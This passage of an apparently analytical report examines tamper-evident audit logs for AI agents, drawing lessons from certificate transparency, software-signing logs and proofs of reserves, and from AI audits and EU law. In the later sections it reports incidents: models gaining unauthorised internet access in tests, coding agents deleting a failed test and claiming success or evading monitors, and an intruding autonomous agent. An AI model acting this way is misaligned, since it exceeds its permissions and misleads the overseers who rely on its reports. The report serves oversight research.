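The logs cover billions of certificates, but an inclusion proof for one certificate among a billion takes only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Storing and reading the logs has caused far more trouble. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs, divides them into shards by date. Its *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) put each shard at 5 to 10 terabytes. A test log had failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes, and clients trying to read entire logs had repeatedly overloaded the databases. Rate limits protected the databases but slowed the search for bad certificates.

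The hypothetical fleet's event records for six months total 94 gigabytes, about a hundredth of a large certificate log shard. Even with 20-kilobyte payloads, the total would be under 4 terabytes, which is less than certificate logs have already handled.

### Logs made of static files

The older logs looked up entries and computed proofs from a database on request. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, designed a replacement with help from Let's Encrypt and others. It divides the tree into tiles, which are files of up to 256 hashes that never change once full. Readers download the tiles they need and compute the proof themselves. For a log of a billion certificates, they download four tiles totaling up to 32 kilobytes. That is much more than the 960-byte proof, but Valsorda points out that ordinary cloud storage and caches can handle all read requests with static files.

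*The Sunlight CT log* (Valsorda, 2023) describes a log designed to handle 30 times the rate of certificate issuance at the time, at 2% to 10% of the cost. The design also removes the merge delay. Older logs could respond with a promise to add a certificate later, usually within 24 hours, whereas the new kind adds it before responding. Logs for AI agents could use either approach. A promise lets the agent continue at once but proves nothing if the log breaks it, while waiting for inclusion could add a second or so to every call.

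Operators and critics disagree about how much the old design cost. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt's cost figure for its older logs and disputes it. In *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, the security publisher Feisty Duck gives Valsorda's cost figure for Tuscolo, the first log of the new design.

| Logs | Cost per year | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt's older logs | "Approaching seven figures" | Let's Encrypt |
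| The same workload on Amazon's databases | At most $100,000–200,000 | MerkleMap |
| The same workload on dedicated hardware | Under $20,000 | MerkleMap |
| Tuscolo, new design | About $10,000 | Valsorda |

MerkleMap isn't neutral, because it runs a search service that reads the logs and has refused to support the new format. Its estimates cover infrastructure but not staff. But if its figure for dedicated hardware is roughly right, much of the saving comes from leaving managed cloud databases rather than from the tiles. At $10,000 a year, a log would cost the fleet less than 0.003 cents per call.

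The new design is replacing the old one anyway. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reported that browsers had begun to accept it, at first only alongside a traditional log. Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) then set 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date for Let's Encrypt's older logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only new-design logs.

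Errors in an append-only log are hard to fix once others rely on it. McPherrin (2025), in *Let's Encrypt Static Logs reset*, explained that Let's Encrypt scrapped its first year of Sunlight shards and started new ones before applying for browsers' trust. It could do so only because nobody relied on the shards yet. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted a hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, so it couldn't repair the log without breaking the promise never to change an entry, and the log had to stop accepting certificates. An operator of agent logs needs to decide in advance how to handle such an error, for example by closing the damaged log with a signed explanation and starting another.

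Old logs also have to be stored. Google has kept copies of many retired Certificate Transparency logs, but Valsorda (2025), in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, thought this could not be sustained indefinitely. Valsorda's prototype repackages the logs as tiles for the Internet Archive. An operator cannot give private agent logs to a public archive, so it has to pay to store them for as long as a dispute might arise.

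### Bad certificates, found early and late

In September 2015, Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it during a test. Later searches of the logs revealed more unauthorised Symantec certificates, so outsiders could contradict the company's own count. By late 2018, Chrome no longer trusted any certificates from Symantec's old systems.

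In a worse case, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that the network company Cloudflare runs. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from a post on a mailing list. Cloudflare, which sells certificate monitoring to others, admitted that its own monitoring had failed to alert it. Few browsers trusted Fina, which limited the danger.

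A certificate is also easier to check than an agent's actions. Google only needs to know whether it requested the certificate, which it does. To check a log entry showing that an agent sent 4,800 euros to Hartmann Print, a monitor has to know about the invoice, the contract and the manager's refusal.

### Software signatures in Rekor

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets programmers sign software without keeping long-term keys. Its public log, Rekor, records each signature with a hash of the software and the signer's identity, while the software is stored elsewhere. This resembles the split between event record and payload. However, the identity is often an email address, which stays public permanently.

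Rekor holds hundreds of millions of entries, and an inclusion proof takes about a kilobyte. In 2025 Sigstore released a second version built on tiles, citing lower cost and simpler maintenance. The new version lacks two earlier features that might be useful in an agent log. It no longer provides a trusted time for each entry, so signers need a separate timestamping authority, and it no longer offers a search index. Figuera uses Rekor as Sello's reference log, but Sello relies on the log's own time to decide which receipts remain valid after a key is stolen, and owners find their receipts by searching. With the new version, both features would need another service.

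In December 2024, attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into two releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, by corrupting files that the project's automated build system reused. The build system gave both releases valid signatures. The attackers then used a stolen access token to publish two more releases without such signatures. The signing log helped investigators work out how the attackers had produced each pair.

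It protected nobody at the time, because the standard installer didn't check for signatures. It accepted the unsigned releases, whereas a browser would reject an unlogged certificate. Checking would have stopped only the second pair of releases. The first pair was malicious but had been signed by a genuine system, just as a recorder will sign a false value that its source supplies.

### Age checks on phones

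In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge age checks to its phone wallet and published the code. The phone holds a digital identity document with the issuer's signature. When a website asks whether the user is over 18, the phone proves that

1. a recognised issuer signed the document,
2. the document states that its holder is over 18, and
3. the key tied to the document signed this website's request.

The website doesn't receive the name, date of birth or issuer's signature, so two websites cannot use the signature to recognise the same user.

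Frigo and shelat of Google reported in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone needs about 1.2 seconds to produce the whole proof and 60 milliseconds to prove the issuer's signature alone. These times are short for documents that use ordinary ECDSA signatures and SHA-256, which are slow to prove by general-purpose methods. The method also needs no trusted setup.

Based on these figures, SHA-256 may be less of an obstacle for agent logs than it appeared from the estimate of 39 laptop-days for one day's records. A signed document of about two kilobytes needs about 32 blocks of SHA-256, and the fleet's daily log needs 11.1 million. If proving time grew in proportion, a phone would take just under five days, and several servers could probably keep up with the log. This estimate is rough because the proofs may not scale evenly and part of the 1.2 seconds is spent on signatures.

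The proof does not show who is holding the phone. A teenager with a parent's unlocked phone may pass an age check, depending on what the wallet requires before it produces the proof. Similarly, a valid credential presented by an agent shows what somebody authorised, but not which program is using it.

### What exchanges prove about their reserves

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars that it didn't have. Other exchanges then rushed to publish proofs of reserves. Write b₁ to bₙ for what the exchange owes each customer. The exchange commits to all the balances in a Merkle tree and proves in zero knowledge that

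b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = L, with every bᵢ ≥ 0

A cryptocurrency exchange publishes the total it owes customers, identifies wallets that hold at least that much, and gives each customer a proof that the total includes their balance. Earlier versions without zero-knowledge proofs stored subtotals in the Merkle tree of balances, which could reveal a customer's balance to someone in a neighbouring position in the tree.

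The requirement that no balance be negative is essential. FTX had let its sister firm, Alameda Research, run up a very large negative balance. Including that balance in the total would have cancelled out much of what FTX owed everyone else.

Binance, the largest exchange, has published proofs of this kind since 2023. Its code splits customers into batches of several hundred and proves each batch with Groth16, so the work can be spread over many machines. OKX uses hash-based proofs that need no trusted setup. Reliable figures for the computing time are scarce, but exchanges with millions of customers publish these proofs regularly, so proofs over whole private ledgers are clearly practical when the operator designs the ledger for them.

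The proof doesn't show that every debt is in the tree. Customers can detect a missing account only if they check. The chance of detection follows the same formula as for proving a random sample of model calls. If one customer in 200 checks and the exchange leaves out accounts at random, the chance of discovery is 39% for 100 missing accounts and 99.3% for 1,000. A dishonest exchange would choose dormant accounts, which would make discovery much less likely. It could also omit a bank loan, which no customer could check against their own balance, or borrow coins for the day of the snapshot. In March 2023 the PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the United States, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and don't provide meaningful assurance.

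### Moving these designs to agent logs

The fleet's operator could usefully borrow an idea from proofs of reserves by sending every supplier an inclusion proof for its payment. Suppliers such as Hartmann Print know what they received, so they would notice a missing entry or a wrong amount, which makes this a check on the log's completeness. The check fails if the recipient is an accomplice, and it can't cover most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file, because they have no recipient.

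Privacy is a bigger obstacle than size. Certificates are public, so the new logs serve entries in bundles of 256. An auditor who fetched one agent event this way would also receive 255 others. The operator can still publish the tiles of hashes if it salts the payloads' hashes, and it can serve event records one at a time behind an access check, although this gives up some of the savings from static files.

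Certificates and balances also have a fixed meaning. An exchange can write one circuit and use it for years because every entry is an amount it owes. An operator of AI agents adds tools and changes their arguments, and each change can require a new rule. Proofs of reserves therefore support the claim that an operator can prove payments obey a cap, but they provide little evidence that it could keep circuits up to date for the dozens of tools its agents use.

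### Recorders and receipts for agents

Adoption of verifiable audit records for agents has barely begun. Figuera found no services issuing Sello receipts in 2026 and attributes this to weak incentives, because a service gains nothing from issuing receipts unless customers or regulators demand them. Firms instead use ordinary monitoring products, such as Langfuse and LangSmith, at scale.

Figuera compared Sello with seven other designs and concluded that the called service doesn't sign in any of those seven. That is somewhat unfair to Signet, an open-source project, because Figuera also describes it as letting an MCP server sign responses with its own key. The other designs mostly leave signing to the agent's platform or to a gateway on the operator's side. Pipelock, for example, runs its signer as a separate program that the operator still controls, and lists signing by an independent witness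 as a future plan.

Simple recorders are easy to obtain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that writes a hash-chained line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. The package is about 5,300 lines long, and a developer can attach it to an agent with one line of code. It hashes arguments and keeps a summary, redacting secrets and personal data that it detects by pattern matching.

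Kuan proposes anchoring the records with an outside witness that periodically stores the record count and the latest hash, and he hopes to fund the project by selling this service. For customers of an agent vendor, the witness is the first thing to ask about.

Kuan expects vendors to adopt such logs to win customers, and says insurers are beginning to ask about them. Although he has a reason to be optimistic, he told Zorz that current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying out the package. Independent reports of firms relying on externally witnessed agent logs in production are hard to find, so the measured costs have not been tested over years of upgrades, outages and disputes.

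Kuan cites an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for better logs. In July 2026, an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions there over five days, and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Copies of the logs stored elsewhere would have helped them most, since a hash chain cannot restore missing entries. An intruder also has no reason to run the victim's recorder, so the victim depends on what its own systems logged.

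Proofs between agents are at an even earlier stage. CCTI, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, announced its founding on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British public research agency. In its example, a manufacturer's agent checks a new supplier's claims about production, emissions and finances without seeing the confidential records. The centre plans to bind data to its source and build proofs on top of that. It hypothesizes that agents could then reach agreements they otherwise would not.

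### Auditors who read the files

In current audits of frontier AI companies, the auditor reads confidential material and the public sees only some of it, which is almost the opposite of a zero-knowledge proof. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, shortly after joining a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators.

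In a review from the same month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew on the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic argued. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

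Outsiders would have learned nothing about this weakness if Anthropic had published a hash of every monitoring log. A zero-knowledge proof might have established what share of sessions a monitor had covered, but the reviewers would have had to know which failure to look for before they could ask for the right proof. Auditors who read examples can check for known problems and also find ones they had not thought to look for.

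A valid proof that a figure is below a threshold can hide how close it is, as a later METR review illustrates. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A proof that this indicator was below 2 would have been valid but would have hidden the narrow margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

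Some errors arise when a record is summarized. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. Hashing the survey would have preserved the blank answer without correcting the count. A proof could have caught the mistake if someone had specified beforehand how to treat blanks, but recounting a small survey is easier. METR had access to redacted passages, internal reviews and answers to more than two dozen questions for that review, as its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes.

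### Transcripts that a search missed

Anthropic's investigation of security incidents shows why it matters how audit records are selected for review. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

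Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

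The records existed, so the problem was retrieving them. A Merkle tree over all test runs would have given METR a fixed list to compare with the transcripts it received, but it wouldn't necessarily have identified the relevant runs. If the event records had included a field for internet access, the misconfigured tests might well have been labelled "none", and the web addresses in the payloads would have been the evidence that the label was wrong.

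Payloads also matter for detecting everyday misconduct. Selena Zhang of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of misrepresented success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitors. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. A hash chain would have preserved both the deletion and the false report without flagging either. A rule against deleting tests is easy to check, but it would also flag every legitimate deletion.

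### How far one auditor's access goes

Readers of METR's reviews have to rely on METR. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could also disclose that redactions existed and whether the findings depended on them, which is useful but doesn't let anyone else check the reasoning. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback and defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details.

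Anthropic could publish a salted hash of each redacted passage, and METR could confirm that it had read the text behind each hash. A second auditor or a court could later verify that it was seeing the same text. Publishing the hashes would cost almost nothing and would not reveal the redacted text, but they would show only that the text had not changed, and somebody else would still have to judge it as evidence.

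METR also depended on what the company supplied. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, with no independent record to check whether its examples were complete or representative. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it made no redactions. In the later assessment, METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received the unreleased models to test, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

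The reviews cover only one auditor and one company, which volunteered, so the sample is too small to estimate how often private files change an auditor's conclusions. The reviews also don't compare reading the files with cryptographic checks, since METR's disagreements were about what the evidence meant and nobody alleged that Anthropic had altered its logs. Researchers could compare the two methods fairly by planting known faults in a set of agent logs, giving one team the full files and another only verified event records and proofs, and counting the faults each team finds.

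## What laws and standards require auditors to see

METR read Anthropic's files because Anthropic agreed. Public authorities can demand records without an operator's agreement, and the EU has some of the most detailed rules on what they may demand from operators of AI systems. Its AI Act requires certain systems to keep logs and gives authorities access to them, but it doesn't require the logs to be verifiable.

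### Which agents the logging duties cover

The duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product they cover, such as a lift or a medical device. Paying invoices is on neither list, so the Act doesn't require a log for the agent that paid Hartmann Print. Tax and accounting law still require records of the payment. The duties would apply if the firm used an agent to decide who gets a loan.

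The Act splits the operator's role between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own agent is both the provider and the deployer.

| Provision | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Automatic logging over the system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
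| Article 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and cooperate with authorities |
| Article 78 | Authorities | Request only what is strictly necessary, protect it, and delete it after use |

The duties on providers and deployers don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, delays them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Some online copies of the Act are out of date. For example, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows 2 August 2026.

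Systems already on the market on those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lending agent launched in early 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. But operators often give agents new models and tools, and they will probably disagree with authorities about which updates are significant.

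### Logging without tamper-evidence

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The log must cover events relevant to spotting risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures, outside timestamps or copies beyond the operator's control, so an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit may be enough.

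Article 12 requires traceability, but its text doesn't require demonstrable completeness or integrity, which *Mandato* treats as the decisive property under the article. Both are sensible design goals, and a regulator might conclude that an editable log gives poor traceability.

Other rules protect logs against outsiders. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software products, requires protection against changes that the user hasn't authorised. Neither rule stops an operator from editing its own log. However, under the AI Act, an operator that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

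Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A log that held only a hash of the input would not meet this requirement. For other systems, the required content depends on the purpose, but hashes alone would rarely help anyone identify a risk, so the operator has to keep at least some payloads.

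The AI Act also doesn't require anyone to keep the independent records that auditors need to test whether logs are complete, such as bank statements or a mail gateway's delivery log. Its retention rules cover only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically.

Six months is the minimum retention period, and the actual period must suit the system's purpose. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can impose fines for five years after an infringement ends, so a provider that deletes everything after six months may lack the records it needs to defend itself. Five years of event records for the hypothetical fleet would take up about 935 gigabytes, and payloads of 20 kilobytes each would add another 37 terabytes. That storage is affordable, but keeping personal data that long must be justified under data-protection law.

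### Whether a proof could replace access

Suppose a lender's policy requires a person to review every rejected application. An authority asks for the logs, and the lender offers a zero-knowledge proof that every logged rejection has a reviewer's signature.

The law's wording supports an authority that wants the logs themselves rather than a proof about them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, providers must give "access to the automatically generated logs", and a proof about a log is not access to it. The authority may also want to look for something the proof does not cover, such as reviewers who approved forty rejections a minute. Article 21 binds only providers, but a deployer cannot refuse on that ground, because the European Commission's *Article 74* extends the EU's general law on product inspections to deployers. Under that law, authorities can demand relevant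 data and take copies. The European Union's amending regulation also lets the AI Office's inspectors copy records on any medium for the systems it supervises, which include agents that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The lender's best argument rests on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, under which authorities "shall request only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. If an authority can answer its question from a proof, the lender can argue that the applicants' files are no longer necessary. The argument is reasonable, but it is weakened by Article 74, which allows access to source code only after checks based on data and documentation have proved insufficient and sets no such condition for logs.

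Case law also supports showing the information itself to authorities. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment, and she asked how the assessment had reached its result. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that the same approach should govern the Act's transparency duties for general-purpose models. The paper discusses summaries of training data and the case concerned data-protection law, so the reasoning applies to agent logs only by analogy. It still fits well, because an operator that answers every request with a proof decides for itself what the authority may see, which the Court refused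 to let firms do.

A proof is more likely to shorten an inspection than to replace it. The lender could hand over its anchored root and the proof, and the authority could then check a random sample of rejections instead of copying every file. That would respect Article 78 and still let the authority choose its evidence. The AI Office can also make a "simple request", which a firm may decline, or a binding one. A firm could answer either with a proof, but a valid proof based on an incomplete log might count as misleading information and lead to a fine.

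Article 78's confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year earlier than some guides show, under the rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The article protects trade secrets and gives special protection to "sensitive operational data", a term the Act uses only for data about preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. An operator's prices and prompts fall outside that term, so they get only the ordinary protection.

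These provisions give private auditors no right of access unless the AI Office appoints them to assist it, as the amending regulation permits. An insurer or customer has to negotiate access in a contract. It may choose to accept a zero-knowledge proof, so such proofs face the fewest legal obstacles in private audits.

### Personal data and hashes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires operators to demonstrate that they comply (Articles 5(2) and 24), which favours keeping good records. But it also limits the personal data they may process to what is necessary for the purpose (Article 5(1)(c)).

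Gopalakrishna uses the second rule to argue for proofs. A retail client's order is personal data, so sending its amount to a risk agent that only has to check a limit processes more data than the purpose requires. Article 25 also requires firms to implement data minimisation through technical and organisational measures, and Gopalakrishna thinks a proof suits this better than a promise not to misuse the data. This doesn't make proofs compulsory, because the duty under Article 25 depends on cost and the state of the art, and firms can choose their measures. But if a proof takes 12 milliseconds, a firm will find it harder to argue that proofs are too expensive to implement.

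Whether a hash is personal data depends on who holds it and what else they can obtain. An unsalted hash of a phone number is personal data, because anyone can recover the number by guessing. A salted hash is still personal data for an operator that keeps the salt and the payload, but it may not be for an auditor who has only the event record. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace names isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people.

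The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, issued draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. The draft treated encrypted and hashed personal data as generally still personal data, and rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. It preferred designs that keep the data elsewhere and put at most a commitment or a keyed hash on the chain. The EDPB adopted the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The title of PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) indicates that the main advice is to keep personal data off the chain.

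Operators of agent recorders can easily follow this advice, because an anchor contains a single root. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a 32-byte root, a pointer to the previous root, the sender's address and the time on the blockchain. If the records beneath the root are salted, nobody can use it to identify a supplier's bookkeeper. The address could identify a person if the operator is a sole trader. Publishing individual event records is riskier, since they can't be removed from a public log and their metadata may describe somebody's behaviour.

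The test for when a leftover hash stops being personal data may still change. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the Board was consulting on draft guidelines about anonymisation, which bear directly on that test.

### Erasure by destroying a key

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an operator to erase their data. The operator can refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim, among other exceptions. A lender could therefore refuse to erase an application from its log during the six months that the AI Act prescribes, but it could keep only the information that the Act requires. After that, it would need another reason to refuse.

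Destroying the decryption key makes a payload unreadable but leaves the encrypted text in place. Whether this counts as erasure is disputed.

Supporters of erasing data by destroying its encryption key can point to the GDPR's test, under which data is personal only if somebody has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. Without the key, nobody has such means. NIST accepts this method for clearing storage devices. The method also covers backups, which ordinary deletion often misses. Austria's data-protection authority decided in 2018 that a firm may erase data by anonymising it, which supports the view that the result matters more in law than how it is achieved.

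The GDPR grants a right to erasure, but destroying the key to an encrypted record only makes the record inaccessible. Nobody can prove that no copy of the key survives, and the encryption may one day be broken. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, said in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that deleting the secret behind a keyed hash or a commitment comes close to erasure in effect but isn't erasure in the strict sense.

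The supporters have the better case when each payload has its own random key and the operator also deletes the salt. The December 2026 warnings were about RSA and elliptic curves, but recorders normally encrypt payloads with symmetric ciphers. The case is much weaker for Figuera's publicly logged receipts, which rely on an elliptic curve. One private key opens all of them, so the owner can't erase one person's data without losing every other receipt.

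An operator that keeps the log on its own servers can avoid most of the dispute by deleting the encrypted payload as well as the key. It then relies on key destruction only for backups and for copies it cannot reach. It also needs a way to suspend deletion, because the AI Office can order a firm under its supervision to retain all data needed to assess compliance.

### The legal weight of a timestamp

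eIDAS is the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, such as signatures, seals and timestamps. A service is "qualified" if its provider meets stricter requirements and a national body supervises it. Qualified services give their users an advantage in court:

| Qualified service | What a court presumes |
|---|---|
| Timestamp (Article 41) | The date and time are accurate, and the data bound to them is intact |
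| Seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature (Article 35) | The data is intact and came from the organisation named |
| Electronic ledger (Article 45k) | The records are intact and in the correct order |

Suppose the firm obtained a qualified timestamp for its daily root on 1 December 2026, and Hartmann Print later claims that the firm wrote the log in the spring. The court would presume that the root existed on 1 December unless Hartmann Print proved otherwise. With an ordinary timestamp, the firm would have to persuade the court that the root existed then, although the court could not reject the timestamp merely for being electronic or unqualified.

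Firms can already buy qualified timestamps and seals. *Mandato* plans to issue sealed extracts of the log as court evidence, but this depends on a partnership that is still under discussion.

The presumption applies to the root because that is the data the provider timestamped. A court then needs the inclusion proof, and perhaps an expert, to connect the root to the payment. More importantly, a false entry written before the timestamp still counts as intact, and the presumption doesn't cover whether the log is complete. An operator's own qualified seal proves that the operator issued the log, which nobody usually disputes. A seal from an independent witness, or from the bank that carried out the payment, would be stronger evidence.

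Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 added rules on electronic ledgers to eIDAS. A qualified ledger must make any later change immediately detectable, which is closer to a legal definition of tamper-evidence than anything in the AI Act. Qualified providers must also create and manage the ledger, so an anchor on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, which anyone can help operate, gets no legal presumption. An operator who expects a dispute in an EU court should therefore buy a qualified timestamp for its roots, even if it also uses a blockchain.

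Under Recital 14 of the same regulation, member states should build privacy-preserving technologies, "such as zero knowledge proof", into the EU's digital identity wallets. Gopalakrishna writes that EU law now explicitly contemplates predicate disclosure over personal data. That is true of wallets, but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. The binding articles require wallets to support selective disclosure. Neither the recital nor the articles give an AI operator the right to answer an inspection with a zero-knowledge proof.

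### Standards that go further

Technical standards can set requirements that the AI Act leaves open. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's standards, has a working-group draft called AIMS on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty, so the rule applies only to those who choose to implement it.

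AIMS is stricter than the Act about integrity but requires little content. Zhao notes that the seven fields AIMS sets as a minimum include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met the minimum could prove that an agent sent an email without showing who it was sent to. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does ask operators to log such arguments. AIMS also leaves each operator to define its own policy and criteria for compliance, so an auditor could not test a claim against the standard alone. It does specify that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation.

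Other drafts cover different pieces:

- A second IETF draft defines a hash-chained format for agents' audit records. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it has no Merkle batches, anchoring or selective disclosure, and nobody has published an evaluation with it.
- The IETF's SCITT project, which began with software supply chains, specifies public logs that issue receipts for signed statements. Such a receipt proves only that the log registered the statement, whereas Figuera's come from the service that acted.
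- NIST's draft AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models, and leaves whole AI systems to future work.
- European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on AI system logging.

The European draft could matter most for the AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers who use another method must show that it is adequate. A tamper-evidence clause in the European standard would therefore make hash chains the easy way to comply with Article 12, without a change to the law.

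### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The United States is relying on voluntary commitments for now. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

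The reported terms set a deadline for the companies to hire auditors but no minimum for which logs, models or staff those auditors can access. Without one, each auditor's access depends on its contract, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that sees only summaries. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies may sign audit contracts before they know what the standards will require. An auditor negotiating now could ask for regular copies of the anchored roots, a list of everything that was logged, and the right to choose which entries to open.
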